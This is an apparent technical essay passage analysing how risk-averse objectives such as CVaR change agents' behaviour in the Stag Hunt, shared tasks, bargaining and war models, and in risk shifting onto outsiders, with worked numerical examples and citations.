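The payoffs come from *The Price of Paranoia*, which derives a similar rise in the threshold for entropic value-at-risk. In the last column below, the reward for a joint stag hunt is 100 instead of 5.

| α | Confidence needed, stag pays 5 | Confidence needed, stag pays 100 |
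|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 70% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 53% |
| 1/3 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

A bigger prize can lower the threshold almost to zero for a risk-neutral hunter but barely changes it for a very cautious one. As in Chicken, α limits the prize's effect, because here the threshold never falls below 1 - α, however large the prize.

These thresholds are hard to meet while agents are still learning. Learning algorithms usually make an agent sometimes try random actions to learn their effects. A partner that means to cooperate but picks at random between the two actions 8% of the time will defect 4% of the time. That is too often for a hunter with α = 0.1, even one that knows exactly how often its partner defects.

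### Distrust that confirms itself

Suppose two hunters with α = 0.1 are each 90% sure that the other will cooperate. In the worst 10% of outcomes, the other hunter always defects, so each values hunting the stag at -5 and catching a hare at 2. Both therefore catch hares, and each sees the defection it was guarding against.

Suppose the hunters learn by fictitious play, the simple learning model from the overtaking game, and each starts as if it remembered 100 encounters in which the other defected 10 times. Two cautious hunters defect in every encounter and earn 2 each time. After 100 more encounters, their confidence that the other will cooperate has fallen from 90% to 45%. Two neutral hunters with the same memories cooperate in every encounter and earn 5 each time, and their confidence rises to 95%.

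The damage also persists after the caution is removed. After 29 encounters, the cautious hunters' confidence has dropped below 70%, and from then on even a neutral hunter with the same record would defect. If a designer switched both agents back to expected return at that stage, their behaviour would not change. The caution would even seem justified, since the record contains 29 defections in a row and no sign that it had caused them.

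A cautious hunter paired with a neutral one causes a different kind of harm. The cautious hunter catches hares from the start and collects 2 every time. The neutral one keeps hunting the stag for 29 encounters, getting -5 each time for a total of -145, before it gives up. This is a clear example of risk shifting, because the cautious hunter raises its own worst case from -5 to 2 by leaving its partner to face the stag alone.

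In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who are each certain the other will cooperate still do so under CVaR at any α, but CVaR narrows the range of starting beliefs that lead to cooperation. Two hunters who start out 90% confident in each other cooperate and grow more confident if α is slightly above 1/3, but defect and grow less confident if it is slightly below. A small difference in a training parameter can therefore determine whether a pair always cooperates or never does.

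### A task that one contributor can complete

The same pessimism has the opposite effect when one agent can do the job alone. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a free-rider problem in which each of two agents receives 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4. Qu and colleagues use the same numbers.

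An agent that contributes gets 0.6 for certain. An agent that shirks gets 1 if its partner contributes and nothing otherwise, so a neutral agent shirks when it is more than 60% sure of its partner. For a CVaR agent, the worst case is that the partner shirks too. It contributes unless its confidence in the partner is at least

1 - 0.4α

which is 96% at α = 0.1. Two neutral agents who are 90% sure of each other both shirk, and the task fails. Two cautious agents with the same beliefs both contribute.

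Because both agents are cautious, each sees its partner contribute and grows more confident in it. If both start with 100 remembered encounters, 90 of them good, their confidence reaches 96% after about 150 successes. Both then feel safe enough to shirk, and the task fails. The failure lowers their confidence, so they contribute again. In the long run they fail together about once in 25 encounters. Two identical neutral agents fail about 50 times in a row at first, and 40% of the time in the long run.

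When a cautious agent meets a neutral one, the task never fails, but the cautious agent does all the work. It gets 0.6 each time and its partner gets 1. Anyone outside the game who depends on the task is safe, and the cautious agent bears the burden of this safety, whereas in the Stag Hunt its partner did.

### What a partner's failure does to the value of cooperating

A partner's failure makes an agent's own cooperation worthless in the Stag Hunt but necessary in the shared task. With the standard payoff letters, cooperating gains an agent R - T if the partner cooperates and S - P if the partner fails. In the games below, a partner's failure never makes an agent better off, so a CVaR agent moves weight from R - T to S - P.

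| Game | Gain if partner cooperates (R - T) | Gain if partner fails (S - P) | Neutral agent cooperates | Agent with α = 0.1 cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (5, 2, -5) | 3 | -7 | if at least 70% sure of partner | if at least 97% sure |
| Shared task | -0.4 | 0.6 | unless over 60% sure | unless over 96% sure |
| Chicken (overtaking) | -15 | 50 | unless over 77% sure | unless over 97.7% sure |
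| Prisoner's Dilemma | -2 | -1 | never | never |

The shared task is closely related to Chicken, which is why caution helps in both. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both gains are negative, so changing the weight makes no difference.

Larger groups can combine the two patterns. Suppose three agents share a task that needs two contributors, with the same reward and cost, and each agent believes that each of the others will independently contribute with 90% probability. Both of the others will probably contribute, so a risk-neutral agent shirks. In the moderately bad case, only one of them contributes, so the agent's own contribution is decisive. In the worst case, neither does, and its contribution is wasted. An agent therefore contributes if its α is between about 0.017 and 0.45, and shirks if it is less cautious or more cautious than that. In this game, a designer who found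 that some caution improved cooperation and then added more could end up with no cooperation.

### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied this problem in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, long before anyone trained agents on CVaR. They asked which of two equilibria uncertain players would settle on. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that does best against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Hunting hares is risk-dominant in the example, because a risk-neutral hunter would need to be 70% confident that the partner will hunt the stag, and the criterion assumes only 50%. If the stag is worth 100, hunting it becomes risk-dominant.

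Risk dominance, as Harsanyi and Selten define it, depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose, so it isn't a worst-case rule, although some authors treat it as one. For example, *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) explains the risk dominance of hares by comparing the worst payoff from each action. That comparison favours hares in every Stag Hunt, even when catching the stag has a payoff of 100.

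If a partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a hunter that maximizes CVaR with α of 0.5 or less considers only the cases in which the partner defects. It therefore hunts hares in every Stag Hunt, however large the reward for cooperating.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, the best-known version of the argument is the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed using the Stag Hunt in 1978. A state arms because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour can't tell defensive preparations from aggressive ones, so it arms too, and both end up less secure than if neither had armed. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, also reads Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government as a Stag Hunt in which people defect out of fear.

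Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when a state that cooperates alone has less to lose, for instance because defending is easier than attacking. Reducing that loss helps neutral agents cooperate much more than it helps cautious ones. If a lone cooperator in the Stag Hunt gets 1 instead of -5, a neutral agent needs to be only 25% confident that its partner will cooperate, but one with α = 0.1 still needs to be 92.5% confident. Two such cautious agents would still defect if each were 90% sure that the other would cooperate.

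Mutual defection only disappoints the hunters, who still get 2 each, but two armed states also risk war. Suppose that whenever both arm, there is a 0.5% chance of a war that leaves each with -100 instead of 2. Two risk-neutral states disarm if each is 90% sure that the other will, so they never face this risk. Two states with α = 0.1 arm, and they keep arming even when each is certain that the other will arm. The CVaR of arming is then -3.1, which accounts for the war but is still better than the -5 from disarming alone. Over 100 encounters, the chance of at least one war is 39%.

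In this example, caution causes the joint catastrophe. Both states account for the risk of war, but each compares the tail of its own outcomes when armed with the tail when defenceless, and neither can make both disarm. If the chance of war were above about 0.7%, a cautious state that was certain the other would arm would prefer to disarm alone.

### Treating the other agent as friend or foe

In 2001, Michael Littman introduced friend-or-foe Q-learning, in which a learning agent is told in advance whether to treat each other agent as a friend or a foe. The algorithm assumes that a friend will take the action that is best for the learning agent and that a foe will take the action that is worst for it.

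Two agents labelled as each other's foes play their maximin strategies, so they hunt hares in the Stag Hunt and both contribute to the shared task. Two agents labelled as friends hunt the stag together, but in the shared task each assumes that the other will do the work, and both get nothing. The foes in the Stag Hunt and the friends in the shared task both do badly because of what they assume about their partners. Littman intended the friend label for games with an outcome that gives every player its highest possible payoff, and the shared task has no such outcome. The labels are also fixed, so an agent that wrongly treats its partner as a foe won't correct the mistake, however well the partner behaves.

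### Keeping the imagined adversary close to the real partner

The main fix is to let the imagined adversary depart only slightly from the partner's actual behaviour. CVaR already limits this departure, but only loosely. At α = 0.1, the adversary can turn a 10% chance of defection into a certainty.

Lanzetti and colleagues set a tighter limit. In their strategically robust equilibrium, each agent chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected return when an adversary can shift the others' behaviour up to a distance δ from their equilibrium behaviour. They measure distance by optimal transport, which counts how much probability the adversary moves and how far. With two actions at distance 1 from each other, the adversary can move up to δ of probability from one to the other. At δ = 0 the result is a Nash equilibrium, and once δ is large enough to allow any behaviour, agents play their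 maximin strategies.

In the Stag Hunt, a limit of δ raises the confidence an agent needs to cooperate from 70% to 70% plus δ. With δ = 0.1, two agents who are 90% sure of each other act as if the risk of defection were 20%, so both cooperate and their trust grows. Without the limit, they would treat a small doubt as certain defection.

The repair can also raise payoffs in the shared task. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each agent shirks 40% of the time, the task fails 16% of the time and each agent earns 0.6 on average. With δ = 0.2, each shirks 20% of the time, the task fails 4% of the time and each earns 0.64. Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification". The gain disappears at δ = 0.4, where both agents always contribute and each earns 0.6 again.

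In a third example, a self-driving car approaches a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the Nash equilibrium that suits the car best, it keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses, the payoffs are -50 for the car and -100 for the family. Under the maximin strategies, the car stops and the family still waits. For δ between 0.11 and 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium lies between these extremes, with the car slowing down and the family waiting. Slowing down gives the car a better average payoff than keeping its speed when as few as 3% of pedestrians cross unexpectedly.

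Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, charge the adversary a price instead of setting a limit. They also assume bounded rationality, meaning that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones but not always. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each agent's policy π_i solves

max over π_i of { min over p of { E[R_i when the others play p] + D(p, π_-i) } + εH(π_i) }

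where π_-i is the others' actual equilibrium policy and D is the price of departing from it. With D = KL(p, π_-i)/τ, the inner part is the entropic form of strategic risk aversion. H is the entropy of the agent's own policy, which is highest when all its actions are equally likely, so a larger ε means noisier choices.

The definition avoids the problem of cautious players who refuse to randomise. Agents are averse only to uncertainty about the other players, not to their own randomisation, and Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists. They also show that simple learning algorithms can find one in any finite game, provided that the agents are cautious and noisy enough. That condition doesn't depend on the game's payoffs, which is an advantage because no known method finds Nash equilibria efficiently in all games. With suitable parameters, the equilibrium matches people's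 average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. This is modest evidence about people, since the parameters can differ from game to game.

Gonzales and colleagues prove that the strategically robust equilibrium is a special case, in which departures carry no penalty up to the limit and an infinite penalty beyond it. The choice of penalty still matters. Lanzetti and colleagues object that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives no protection against actions that the partner never takes in equilibrium, because it penalizes them infinitely. The problem is partly resolved if partners choose noisily, because they then take every action at least occasionally.

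### Distrust that survives the repair

Keeping the adversary close to the partner's actual behaviour doesn't help a pair escape mutual defection. If the partner hunts hares, the best response is to hunt hares too, with or without an adversary. This constraint can stop two cooperating agents from defecting because they expect the worst of each other, but it can't restore cooperation once they have stopped trusting each other. It also assumes that an agent knows how its partner behaves, whereas with an unfamiliar partner the agent can only keep the adversary close to a guess.

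Trust can still collapse if the agents are cautious enough. In strategically robust equilibrium, cooperation in the Stag Hunt disappears once δ exceeds 0.3. In the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, noise makes cooperation harder to sustain. With ε = 0.5, two risk-neutral agents can sustain an equilibrium in which each hunts the stag 99.7% of the time and slips into hunting hares otherwise. Once τ exceeds about 0.2, no such equilibrium exists. The adversary magnifies the rare slips roughly eightfold, which makes the stag less attractive, so both agents slip more often, and the adversary magnifies those slips too. In the only remaining equilibrium, both agents almost always hunt hares.

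Gonzales and colleagues saw the same tendency when they computed this equilibrium for a Stag Hunt on a grid, where their most cautious agents settled on hunting hares. With payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, the neutral threshold was exactly 50%, so neither outcome was risk-dominant in Harsanyi and Selten's sense, and the agents' caution could determine which one they reached.

Nguyen and colleagues change the reward itself, subtracting a guilt penalty whenever an agent's partner ends up with less than the agent believes the partner expected. They prove that a large enough penalty can leave mutual cooperation as the only pure equilibrium in Stag Hunts where a lone defector earns more than it would if both defected. But the proof requires the agent to believe that its partner expects more than the payoff from mutual defection. Two agents that have already learned to distrust each other expect exactly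 that payoff, so the penalty is zero and they keep defecting.

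## Theory: risk aversion in bargaining

In a stag hunt, a cautious hunter abandons the stag because it doubts its partner. Bargainers, by contrast, both want an agreement and disagree only about who gets how much. The best-known result in this field is that caution reduces a bargainer's share. Whether that holds for CVaR agents depends on whether the risk lies in the talks failing, in the agreement itself, or in neither.

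### Nash's solution and the price of caution

Suppose two parties can divide one unit, and their utilities are d_1 and d_2 if they fail to agree. John Nash proposed in 1950 that they will choose the division x that solves

max over x of { (u_1(x) - d_1) × (u_2(1 - x) - d_2) }

Nash derived this product from four requirements rather than from a model of how the parties haggle, and maximizing it is the only rule that meets all four. No other agreement may be better for both parties than the chosen one. Parties in identical positions must get equal utility. The chosen agreement must stay the same when options that were not chosen are removed, and when a party's utility is measured on a different scale.

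Suppose the first party gets a share x, which it values at √x, and the second gets the remaining 1 - x, which it values at 1 - x. Both get zero if talks fail. The second party is risk-neutral, and the first is risk-averse because it prefers half for certain to a coin toss for the whole. The product of their utilities, √x(1 - x), is largest at x = 1/3, so the risk-averse party gets one third and the risk-neutral party gets two thirds.

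One way to see why is to compare the risk of breakdown each party would accept for a slightly larger share. At an even split, the neutral party would accept a risk of about 2% to gain another hundredth of the unit, and the cautious party only about 1%. When the neutral party has two thirds and the cautious party one third, both would accept about 1.5%, so neither is more willing than the other to hold out for more.

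In 1981, Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result that replacing a bargainer with one who is more averse to every gamble always benefits the opponent (as restated in Rausser and Simon, 2016, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*). Rausser and Simon also show that the result is fragile. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more cautious about all gambles except those that include breakdown or something nearly as bad, yet is tougher against every opponent. Fear of the very worst outcomes, rather than caution about other gambles, weakens a bargainer, and tail-risk objectives build in that fear.

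### Whether CVaR agents pay it

There is something odd about the classic result. The parties agree on a certain division, so it's unclear why attitudes to risk should affect it at all. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise this objection and rework the problem with Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice. An expected-utility maximiser keeps the probabilities and bends the value of money. Yaari's agent does the reverse. It values a random return R between 0 and 1 at

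U(R) = ∫ g(P(R > t)) dt, for t from 0 to 1

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The agent is risk-averse if g is convex. CVaR belongs to this family, with

g(p) = max(0, 1 - (1 - p)/α)

At α = 0.1, a 95% chance of a prize counts as 50%, and a chance of 90% or less counts as nothing.

Volij and Winter prove that when two risk-averse agents of this kind divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if they disagree, Nash's solution gives each of them half, however risk-averse they are. A CVaR agent with α = 0.1 therefore gets as much as a risk-neutral one. Risk aversion also makes no difference when the agents take turns making offers and only impatience pushes them to settle, because the shares then depend only on their patience.

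Entropic agents do lose by being cautious, because they rank gambles as expected-utility maximisers do. Under Nash's solution with the corresponding exponential utility, an entropic agent dividing 10 units with a risk-neutral one gets about 4.4 at τ = 0.1 and about 2.2 at τ = 1. *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* (2003) finds a sharper contrast under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gain in utility. In a large class of problems, a player gains if its opponent becomes more cautious through its utility function, but loses if the opponent becomes more cautious in how it treats probabilities.

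So the classic result does not carry over to CVaR agents in its usual setting, where the talks cannot collapse. Volij and Winter modify the game so that each refusal carries a small probability that the talks end and both sides get nothing. Caution then lowers an agent's share, as in the classic result. They prove this for functions of the form g(p) = p^a, which do not include CVaR.

For a CVaR agent that recalculates its risk after every refusal, the effect is easy to work out. If a refusal ends the talks 1% of the time, a neutral agent treats it as costing 1% of what it expects to get, and an agent with α = 0.1 as costing 10%. The cautious agent behaves like a bargainer ten times as impatient. Against a neutral opponent, as the chance of collapse per refusal shrinks, its share approaches

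α/(1 + α)

This share is 1/11, or about 9%, at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5 it is one third, the same as for the square-root bargainer. Any chance of breakdown, however small, therefore reduces a CVaR agent's share.

### What caution buys when talks can fail

In Nash's solution the parties always agree, so it can't show whether caution prevents breakdowns. Suppose instead that an agent makes a single demand x, and its counterpart accepts any demand up to some limit. The agent knows only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If x exceeds the limit, both get nothing.

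The demand fails with probability x, so its expected return is x(1 - x). This is highest at x = 1/2, and half the talks fail. An agent that maximises CVaR acts as if the demand failed with probability x/α, so it maximises

x(1 - x/α)

and demands α/2, which fails with probability α/2.

| α | Demand | Talks fail | Agent's average return | Counterpart's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
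| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

At α = 0.1, the agent prevents nine in ten breakdowns by giving up four fifths of its own return. The two parties' combined return rises from 0.5 to 0.95, but the counterpart gets the whole gain and most of what the agent used to get. This would satisfy a designer who cares only about avoiding breakdown, but probably not the agent's owner, which matters if owners choose the training objective.

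A little caution reduces the agent's return only slightly. Lowering the demand from 0.50 to 0.45 prevents a tenth of the breakdowns and reduces the return by 1%. Caution sacrifices even less return when the agent knows more about the counterpart. If the agent knows that the counterpart's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1, an agent with α = 0.1 demands exactly 0.3 and never fails. It earns 0.30, compared with 0.36 for a neutral agent whose talks fail 29% of the time. Most of the lost return in the table comes from not knowing the counterpart.

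If the agent also loses L when its demand fails, a neutral agent demands (1 - L)/2 and a cautious one (α - L)/2, or nothing if that is negative. An agent with α = 0.1 demands nothing once the loss reaches a tenth of the sum at stake, whereas the neutral agent does so only when the loss equals the whole sum. Caution therefore changes behaviour most when failure is moderately bad for the agent, because the neutral agent already holds back when failure would ruin it. Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2020) found in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information* that trained agents' bargains also vary with their risk aversion.

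### When the agreement is the dangerous option

In the cases so far, settling has been the safe choice. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that may leave a party worse off than no agreement, such as a disarmament treaty the other side might break. A cautious party needs better terms before it will sign such an agreement, so its caution can raise its share.

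Suppose two partners can start a joint venture that normally yields 10 for them to divide. There is a 5% chance that it yields nothing and the first partner loses 2, and the second partner cannot cover this loss. If they don't agree, both get zero. When both are risk-neutral, Nash's solution gives the first partner about 5.05 of the 10. If the first partner instead maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1, the average over its worst 10% of outcomes, it weighs failure as if the probability were 50%. It then needs a share of at least 2 to accept the deal, and Nash's solution gives it 6.

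The same caution can also prevent a deal. The lowest acceptable share rises as α falls, and it reaches the full 10 at α = 0.06. A more cautious partner, with α below 0.06, refuses every offer, even though the venture is worth over 9 on average. This is the same problem as in the Stag Hunt, except that here the parties can negotiate. If the disagreement outcome is a war, a cautious party that sees more danger in the treaty than in the war will refuse the treaty and so cause the war.

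*Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes* (Zilcha, Zhou and Safra, 1990) extended the analysis to cases where disagreement is risky too, where the classic result can also fail. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty* (Li, Sun and colleagues) separates two effects for a family of expected-utility functions that includes the exponential one. Risk aversion weakens a party's bargaining position, but it also changes how much there is to gain from agreeing, because it lowers the value the party places on both a risky agreement and a risky disagreement. If only disagreement is risky, there is more to gain, and the opponent always benefits. If the agreement is very risky and disagreement fairly safe, the gain can shrink so much that the opponent loses as well.

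*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* reports a laboratory experiment in which one bargainer keeps whatever is left after paying the other, and so bears the risk in the agreement. These bargainers could benefit from bearing the risk, but the less risk-averse ones were better at doing so, contrary to the theory the experiment tested.

### Hidden attitudes and waiting games

Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition in which each side knows its own attitude to risk but only the distribution of the other's. Both sides start by demanding the same share, more than half, of a flow of income, and neither earns anything until one concedes. Waiting costs income but leaves open the chance that the other side gives in first.

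More risk-averse people concede earlier, but their opponents don't always gain. When everyone comes from a single population and some members become more cautious, the less cautious members benefit and the more cautious ones end up no better or worse off. When the two sides come from separate populations, such as employers and workers, and one side becomes more cautious, the other side does worse. This matches the mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game, where the cautious driver came out ahead.

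If the parties can also choose their opening demands, less risk-averse people can gain by pretending to be more risk-averse. In Nash's framework, they have an incentive to seem less risk-averse instead. Agreement in Osborne's model is also delayed, even if everyone is identical and knows it, because each side is uncertain when the other will act. Risk aversion shortens a party's own wait but does not remove the delay.

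### War as a failure to bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is costly, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the eventual settlement without fighting. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight a war for it that each is equally likely to win. War is worth $30 to a risk-neutral state, so two such states would both prefer any split that gives each between $30 and $70 to war.

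Risk aversion widens this range. For a state with α of 0.5 or less, the worst outcomes are all defeats, so war is worth -$20 and any division is better. Caution again weakens a state's bargaining position, because disagreement is now a gamble. If only one state is cautious, Nash's solution gives it $25 and its risk-neutral rival $75.

Fearon asks why rational states fail to reach a deal when one acceptable to both almost always exists. One cause is private information. If each state is 90% sure of victory, war is worth $70 to each and no division satisfies both. Caution corrects for this moderate overconfidence, since two states with α = 0.1 would each act as if certain to lose, and so would settle. But it does little when both are nearly certain of victory. If each is 99% sure, war is worth $70 even to the cautious states, and they fight.

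States also misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose a target holds one unit and a challenger demands part of it. The challenger would win a war 5% of the time, and fighting costs it nothing. Only the target knows its own cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

| Challenger believes target is | Target is | Demand | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.30 | 50% |
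| Cautious (α = 0.1) | Cautious | 0.525 | 5% |
| Neutral | Cautious | 0.30 | 0% |

The target's caution prevents most of the wars, but if the challenger knows about it, the target has to concede much more. The target would do best to be cautious but seem risk-neutral. Fearon argues that every target has such an incentive to look tough, so a claim that any target can make without risk carries no information. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A convincing signal must be one that a less determined state would be afraid to send, such as mobilising troops, which creates a real risk of war. Cautious states will send fewer such signals, which removes one path to war but leaves their rivals unsure how determined they are.

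Fearon is less persuaded by a second cause of war, disputes over indivisible things such as a throne. Caution can prevent war in these disputes. In the $100 example with an indivisible prize, a risk-neutral state prefers a war worth $30 to conceding for nothing, while a state with α of 0.5 or less would rather concede. Powell (2006) argues that a range of acceptable bargains exists even when the prize is indivisible, and stresses commitment problems, in which large and rapid shifts in power lead to war.

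Commitment problems arise when a state would later have reason to break a deal that both sides now prefer to war. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Caution makes such a state more willing to attack if it is confident of winning now, and less willing if it has doubts. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 a year, and each later year counts for 10% less than the one before, so the total is worth 10. The declining state is certain to win now but would have a 5% chance of losing from next year on. Even if its rival concedes everything this year, a risk-neutral state attacks when war costs less than 4.5. A state with α = 0.1 attacks when war costs less than 9, because it treats the future 5% as 50% and expects to have to concede much more later. If the chance of losing is instead 30% now and 60% later, the risk-neutral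 state attacks when war costs less than 6, and the cautious one never attacks.

Strategic territory creates a similar problem, because giving it up makes the next demand harder to resist. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Ceding the islands would have been a risky agreement in Roth and Rothblum's sense, and a more cautious government would have had more reason to refuse.

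When striking first gives a large advantage, neither side can trust the other to keep the peace. A surprise attack that works 90% of the time is worthless to an agent with α = 0.1, but one that works 99% of the time is worth 0.9 of the prize, nearly as much as it is worth to a risk-neutral agent. Fearon doubts that a handful of states would fight merely because they feared attack from each other, as in a Stag Hunt, because they could talk. Talking helps less if each side must be 97% sure before it will believe the other.

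Fearon also excludes from his analysis wars that leaders choose because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. An agent in that position has no bad tail in its own return distribution, so under a CVaR objective it demands as much at α = 0.1 as at α = 1.

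## Theory: each agent's own worst case and the joint worst case

CVaR does not restrain the leaders Fearon describes, because their objective leaves out the harm their wars do to other people. How much a risk-averse objective protects people therefore depends on whose losses it includes.

### Three objectives

Let R_1, ..., R_n be the returns of n players, and let O be the combined return of everyone outside the game, which is negative when outsiders come to harm. A designer can apply CVaR to three different quantities:

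- Own tail: agent i maximises CVaR_α(R_i)
- Players' tail: the agents maximise CVaR_α(R_1 + ... + R_n)
- Joint tail: the agents maximise CVaR_α(R_1 + ... + R_n + O)

Gonzales and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, use the own tail.

At any given α, the own tails never add up to more than the players' tail:

CVaR_α(R_1) + ... + CVaR_α(R_n) ≤ CVaR_α(R_1 + ... + R_n)

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this inequality for two returns in one of its proofs. The dual form of CVaR, in which an imagined adversary alters the probabilities of events, explains why it holds. Each agent's own tail has a separate adversary, but the players' tail has only one, who must choose the same altered probabilities for everyone and so can't do more damage than n separate adversaries. The two sides are equal when the same events are worst for everyone, because the separate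 adversaries then all make the same choice.

Suppose two agents each have a 5% chance of losing 10, and α = 0.05.

| How the two disasters are related | Chance that both lose | Sum of own CVaRs | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 5% | -20 | -20 |
| Independent | 0.25% | -20 | -10.5 |
| Never together | 0% | -20 | -10 |

The sum of the agents' individual CVaRs is a lower bound on the CVaR of their total. If each agent can guarantee a CVaR of -10, the CVaR of their total can't be below -20. But each agent's own CVaR is -10 in every row, so neither has a reason to prefer separate disasters to a shared one. Two companies choosing between sharing one power line and using two equally reliable ones would not care whether they both lost power on the same day.

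When the agents' disasters always happen together, their own CVaRs add up to exactly the CVaR of the total. Selfish caution still doesn't serve the common interest, because each agent raises only its own term of the sum. Suppose agent 1 can prevent the shared disaster by giving up 15 units of reward. The CVaR of the total would improve from -20 to -15, but agent 1's own CVaR would fall from -10 to -15, so it won't do this. If a hundred agents shared the disaster, preventing it would save them 1,000 in total but still save agent 1 only 10.

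Agents can solve this second problem by cooperating to raise the sum. *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for networked agents who agree on one shared decision that minimises the average of their local CVaRs. Each agent needs only to sample its own losses and exchange proposed decisions with its neighbours. Such agents would pay the 15. But they would still be indifferent between the three rows of the table, because the average of their own CVaRs is the same in each. The work is partly motivated by the danger of a local power surge cascading into a grid-wide blackout, but an average of local CVaRs gives no extra weight to losses that strike the whole grid at once.

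### Moving a risk onto an outsider

An agent that guards only against its own worst case can also make the joint worst case worse. Suppose an agent faces a 5% chance of losing 10 and can remove it by creating a 5% chance that an outsider loses 30. An automated car makes this kind of choice when it protects its passengers by driving closer to a cyclist. At α = 0.05, the agent's own CVaR improves from -10 to 0, while the joint CVaR, which includes the outsider's loss, falls from -10 to -30. A CVaR that covers only the players also improves from -10 to 0, because it leaves out the outsider's loss. Agents that cooperate perfectly with each other may therefore still endanger outsiders.

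A risk-neutral agent would also shift this risk if it lost nothing by doing so, since its expected return would rise from -0.5 to 0. But it would give up at most 0.5 in return to do so, whereas the agent with α = 0.05 would give up as much as 10. Suppose shifting the risk requires giving up 2, and a safety device that removes the risk for everyone requires giving up 3.

| Action | Own expected return | Own CVaR | Joint CVaR |
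|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | -0.5 | -10 | -10 |
| Shift the risk | -2 | -2 | -32 |
| Buy the device | -3 | -3 | -3 |

The risk-neutral agent does nothing, the own-tail agent shifts the risk and the joint-tail agent buys the device. The own-tail agent's choice leads to a disaster three times as large as the one that would happen if it did nothing. If the device cost 1 instead of 3, the own-tail agent would buy it and the risk-neutral agent still wouldn't. Own-tail caution makes an agent willing to spend more to avoid its own disasters, but others benefit only if prevention is cheaper than shifting the risk.

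A joint-tail objective limits total harm without determining who suffers it, so it still allows some risk shifting. If the outsider stood to lose 8 instead of 30, moving the risk to the outsider would improve the joint CVaR from -10 to -8, even though the outsider had never agreed to bear it.

### Losses beyond the floor

An agent can also be shielded from a disaster without doing anything, if its losses are capped. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

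The same thing happens in training when every crash ends the episode with the same penalty. Suppose an agent's return can't fall below -30, and it can choose a plan with a 5% chance of an accident that does 30 of harm or one with a 4% chance of an accident that does 3,000. Either accident lowers the agent's return by 30, so it prefers the second plan, where accidents are rarer, or is indifferent, whether it maximises expected return, CVaR or the entropic measure, or plays a maximin strategy. The expected harm is 1.5 under the first plan and 120 under the second, but making the agent more cautious won't make it prefer the first. The designer would have to score disasters by their actual size, which means estimating the harm to everyone affected.

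### What robust Markov games guarantee

In a robust Markov game, each agent maximises V_i, its expected return in the worst environment in its own set U_i. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust Nash equilibrium as one in which no agent can raise its V_i by changing only its own policy. If the real environment is in U_i and the other agents keep to their equilibrium policies, agent i's expected return is at least V_i. If the real environment is in every agent's set, the agents' total expected return is at least the sum of the V_i, for the same reason as with CVaR.

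That guarantee is useful but limited. It concerns the average return in the worst environment, so it still allows rare disasters if the average is good. It also doesn't cover outsiders. Farhat and colleagues scale each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1, so the return can't fall below zero.

Roch and Wang (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* that even a zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum when each agent plans for its own worst case, because those worst cases can differ. Suppose two players bet 1 on a coin that they believe to be fair, but each allows for the probability of heads being off by 10 percentage points. Each prepares for a coin that is biased against it, so each values the bet at -0.2. Their values add up to -0.4, although one player's loss is always the other's gain.

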